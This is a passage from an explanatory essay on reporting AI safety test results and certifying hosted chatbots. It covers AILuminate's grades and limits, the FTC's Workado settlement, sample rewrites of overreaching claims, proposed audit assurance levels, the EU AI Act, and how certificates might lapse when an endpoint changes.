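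MLCommons publishes its test's limits alongside the grades. The prompts are artificial, each conversation has only one turn, and a good grade doesn't mean a system is "risk free". Ghosh and colleagues say a system's error band can span several grades, and they think the automated evaluator's mistakes are the biggest source of error. The test represents users with little or moderate knowledge. In one of their preliminary studies, adapting an attack to a model raised the attack's effectiveness from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps, so a grade for resisting fixed prompts may be a poor guide to how well a system resists a determined attacker.

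For a parent, the most serious limit is that AILuminate doesn't test whether medical advice is accurate. It counts medical advice as a violation if it lacks a disclaimer, so a chatbot that recommended twice the safe dose of paracetamol and added "ask your doctor" might not be marked down. Someone who saw only a "Very Good" for specialised advice would be unlikely to guess this.

Ghosh and colleagues designed the single top-level grade to help people without technical training answer yes-or-no questions such as whether to buy a system. That purpose conflicts with the limits, because people who can't interpret an error band are also the most likely to treat "Good" as approval.

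MLCommons tries to control how others use its grades. Its *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* require anyone who quotes a top-level grade to state the system, the language, the benchmark's full name and version, and the date they retrieved the result. The guidelines forbid any suggestion that MLCommons endorses the product. A company that advertises a result must also keep the weights, system prompt and safety features as they were in the test. Companies that break the rules risk a public correction or a permanent ban.

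These rules are stricter than most, but they have two weaknesses. The retrieval date shows when someone looked at the website, which may be long after the test. MLCommons also prohibits anyone from publishing unofficial results. This stops companies from advertising flattering practice scores, but it also stops outsiders who rerun the practice prompts from publishing evidence that a graded system has got worse.

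In February 2026 MLCommons announced a Global Assurance Program that aims to turn benchmark results into a risk label for purchasing and corporate governance. Its backers include Google and Microsoft, both of which have models in the v1.0 results. A label would give buyers even less detail than a grade, so they would depend more on the rules for issuing and withdrawing it.

### When a performance claim becomes an advertisement

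A company that quotes a test in its advertising makes a claim of its own, and may have to defend it. In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, filed a complaint against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. The complaint alleged that Workado's "98 percent" claim was false, misleading or unsubstantiated.

The dispute was about what the figure covered. According to the FTC, Workado said it had developed the detector with a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the underlying model had been trained or fine-tuned only to classify academic text. *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, reports that independent tests found the tool 53% accurate on general content, which an FTC official compared to a coin toss.

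Frankfurt Kurnit, another law firm, dates the final order to 28 August 2025. Under the order, Workado may claim that its detection products are effective only if the claim isn't misleading and the company has "competent and reliable evidence" for it at the time. Workado must also keep that evidence. The case ended in a settlement, so no court ruled on the allegations, and the order binds only Workado.

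The words about timing matter for hosted models. Under a rule like this, a provider that advertised in October that its endpoint "gives safe advice on children's medicines" would need evidence that supports the claim in October. A test from March might not be enough if the provider had replaced the model in June. The provider would find it particularly hard to plead ignorance, since it knows about changes that testers can't see.

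A university team that publishes its counts isn't advertising a product, but its wording affects how easily others can misuse the results. "The detector was right about 98% of texts" is easy to read as a claim about texts in general. That misreading is less likely if the team writes, "The detector was right about 980 of 1,000 student essays, and we tested no other kind of text."

### Five sentences, rewritten

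The sentences below are invented, and so are the facts in the rewritten versions.

| Overreaching sentence | Rewritten sentence | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| "E-chat failed our child safety test." | "Between 14 and 18 September 2026, e-chat's API gave unsafe answers to 62 of our 1,000 requests about children's medicines." | "Failed" implies a pass mark, and the team never set one. "Child safety" is also much wider than medicines. |
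| "E-chat has been independently verified as safe." | "A second university rescored 60 of the 995 responses and disagreed with one." | A checker can verify a past result. No sample of answers can verify that a product is safe. |
| "E-chat is Very Good on safety." | "In September 2026, MLCommons graded e-chat-2026-08-20 'Very Good' on version 1.0 of its official AILuminate test for general-purpose chatbots, in US English." | The new sentence gives the grade a test, a version and a date, and it no longer covers safety in general. |
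| "You can trust e-chat's answers because we are ISO/IEC 42001 certified." | "Our AI management system is certified to ISO/IEC 42001. The certificate does not cover the accuracy of e-chat's answers." | The certificate is real, but its object is the company's management system. |
| "E-chat conforms to the EU AI Act." | "We scored e-chat's answers on four criteria that we based on the EU AI Act. No authority has assessed e-chat under the Act." | A team can borrow ideas from a law for its test, but that doesn't make the result a legal finding. |

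EvalEval's *Evaluation Cards for Policymakers* similarly rejects "This model is the safest" and suggests instead a dated sentence about how much of a model's record is documented and how much comes from independent evaluators.

### Can a disclaimer rescue the headline?

A disclaimer works when a reader can believe both it and the headline. A report can say "E-chat gave 62 unsafe answers" and "we did not test the app", because the second statement limits the first. But "preliminary data" contradicts the title "Safe AI Certificate". If the data are preliminary, the document doesn't certify anything, and changing the title would be simpler than adding a disclaimer.

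AILuminate's warning that "Good" doesn't mean "risk free" passes this test, because few people expect any product to be free of risk. Its exclusion of inaccurate medical advice is a harder case, because most readers would assume that a health grade covers whether the advice is correct. That exclusion should therefore appear right beside the grade.

Even a disclaimer that is compatible with the headline fails if people see the headline without it. People share screenshots, and a provider may quote one line of a report on its website. Before publishing, a team can show the headline alone to a few people outside the project and ask them whether anyone has approved the product and whether the result applies today. If several say yes, the headline needs changing, however good the disclaimer is.

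EvalEval's statement that its Evaluation Cards don't certify any model is convincing partly because the site has no ranking or seal to contradict it.

### The case for a verdict

A hospital manager who is given a result such as "6.2%, with an interval of 3.4% to 9.0%" still has to decide which chatbot to use, if any, and a regulator still has to decide whether to allow a product. If testers refuse to say what is acceptable, someone who knows less about the evidence will decide, perhaps on the basis of the provider's own badge. A vague report can also protect a bad product, because the maker can say that no independent test has found the product unsafe.

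This objection is strong, and more caveats don't answer it. It is better to separate the measurement from the decision and publish both. The hospital can set its own limit and decision rule before it sees any results. It is entitled to do this as a second party, and it knows things the testers don't, such as whether a nurse will read each answer before a parent does.

The testers can help by reporting the limits for which they have enough data to tell whether the model passes. In the September results, e-chat was within a 10% limit even after allowing for sampling error, and it was over a 3% limit. For a limit of 5% or 8%, the hospital would need a larger test to tell. Reporting this is nearly as useful as giving a verdict, and it doesn't require the university to decide how many unsafe answers a hospital should tolerate.

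Some results justify a recommendation. If an endpoint's dosing advice to parents is dangerous in a third of cases, the team should say that parents shouldn't use the endpoint for dosing. This recommendation comes from named people who have given their reasons, and readers can disagree with it. It becomes certification only if the team presents it as a formal finding that the product has met or failed a scheme's requirements.

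### Levels of assurance and levels of access

Graded assurance is a middle option between reporting only a count and certifying. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels for audits of leading AI companies. The level describes how much confidence readers can place in an audit's conclusions, so a company with a higher level isn't necessarily safer.

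- AAL-1 corresponds to the best of current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can speak mainly about a particular system. The paper recommends this level as a baseline for all frontier AI.
- AAL-2 involves more access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at risks across the company. The paper sets it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
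- AAL-3 and AAL-4 take still less on trust. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Neither is technically or organisationally feasible yet.

A live test by an outsider with no private information probably falls short of AAL-1. Brundage and colleagues call assessments based on public information and products "valuable but insufficient", because outsiders can seldom tell whether a company has softened or withheld bad results. The audits they propose would also cover matters that prompts cannot test, such as information security, internal use of models and how managers make safety decisions.

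The paper proposes an accreditation programme for auditors and a body to oversee them, as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board oversees the auditors of US public companies. Several of its authors work for organisations that already evaluate AI models or certify products, and which might gain from a larger market for audits. That doesn't make the proposal wrong, but auditors' customers and critics should also have a say in the standards.

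Stephen Casper and colleagues made the technical case for more access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. She can't examine the parts of a system separately, so she may not know whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter. She may also mistake memorised test answers for ability because she can't check the training data. With white-box access to the weights, she can use the model's internal calculations to search for failures much more efficiently, or retrain the model slightly to see whether a dangerous ability is suppressed rather than absent. The paper also argues for access to documents, code and data from outside the model.

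The argument applies to audits that reach broad conclusions about safety. Counting unsafe answers requires only the answers, so examining the weights wouldn't make the 62 more certain. A certifier of a hosted service would need a live test as well as white-box access, because auditors could study the weights without learning that the provider's routing had sent customers to a faulty server.

### What the law requires or might create

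The phrase "certified under the AI Act" can be meaningless because the EU's Act treats general-purpose models and high-risk systems differently. Developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, must keep technical documentation and give information to companies that build on their models. If a model poses systemic risk, its developer must also evaluate it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Meeting these requirements does not produce a certificate that the model is safe.

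High-risk systems are products with particular uses, such as software that decides which emergency patients doctors see first. Once the Act's rules for them apply, a provider must complete a conformity assessment before putting such a system on the market. For many uses, the provider can do the assessment itself and sign a declaration, which ISO classes as a first-party attestation. Other cases need an outside organisation, called a notified body, which can issue a certificate.

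Under the Act as adopted in 2024, a notified body's certificate can last up to four or five years, depending on the type of system. Chauvin and colleagues found that hosted endpoints changed detectably 0.86 times a year on average. At that rate, the chance of no detectable change in four years is $e^{-0.86 \times 4}$, or about 3%. The Act deals with changes by requiring a new assessment after a "substantial modification", but many changes to an endpoint would be too small to count, and an outsider might be unable to tell which ones do.

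California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI developers or models, and would have given certified developers some protection when people sued over harm. A bad certificate could therefore have made it harder for an injured person to win compensation. AB 1405, as introduced the same year, would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and let the public report misconduct. Enrolment alone isn't accreditation, because it doesn't show that anyone has tested the auditor's competence.

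More laws don't necessarily make reports clearer. Staufer and colleagues examined 21 governance frameworks, including regulations and company policies, and found that most gave little guidance on how to report an audit.

### A certificate for an endpoint that changes

A valid certificate for e-chat would have to cover a defined configuration and lapse when that configuration changed. It might read:

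"Under version 1.3 of our children's medicines scheme, we certify that e-chat-2026-08-20, used through the provider's European API with the system prompt and safeguards listed in Annex A, met the requirement of no more than 2% unsafe answers, after allowing for uncertainty. This certificate expires on 18 December 2026. It is suspended if the provider changes anything in Annex A. Check the public register before relying on it."

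For a live model to be certified, its provider would have to agree to report every change in advance and to prove which model ran. Without that agreement, the certifier couldn't say what the certificate covered. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to state their conditions explicitly and to lapse automatically when an important one no longer holds. Staufer and colleagues suggest triggers such as substantial new training, a change to a component of the system or a new context of use.

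The certifier would also have to keep testing and decide how readily to act on a bad result. Suppose it sends 100 new questions a week and suspends the certificate when six or more answers are unsafe. If e-chat's true rate of unsafe answers rises from 2% to 6%, this rule has a 56% chance of catching the problem in the first week and a 91% chance within three. But if the rate stays at 2%, chance alone triggers the rule in about 1.5% of weeks. Over a year, the chance of at least one unjustified suspension is about 56%.

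A sensible scheme would therefore respond to six unsafe answers by running a larger test within days. ISO/IEC 17000 distinguishes suspension, which is temporary, from withdrawal, which cancels the statement. The certifier could suspend the certificate at once if the answers were dangerous, then restore it if the larger test found nothing wrong or withdraw it if the test confirmed the problem.

The provider's website should show the certificate as a link to the register, with its current status, because a badge saved as a picture would not change if the certifier withdrew the certificate.
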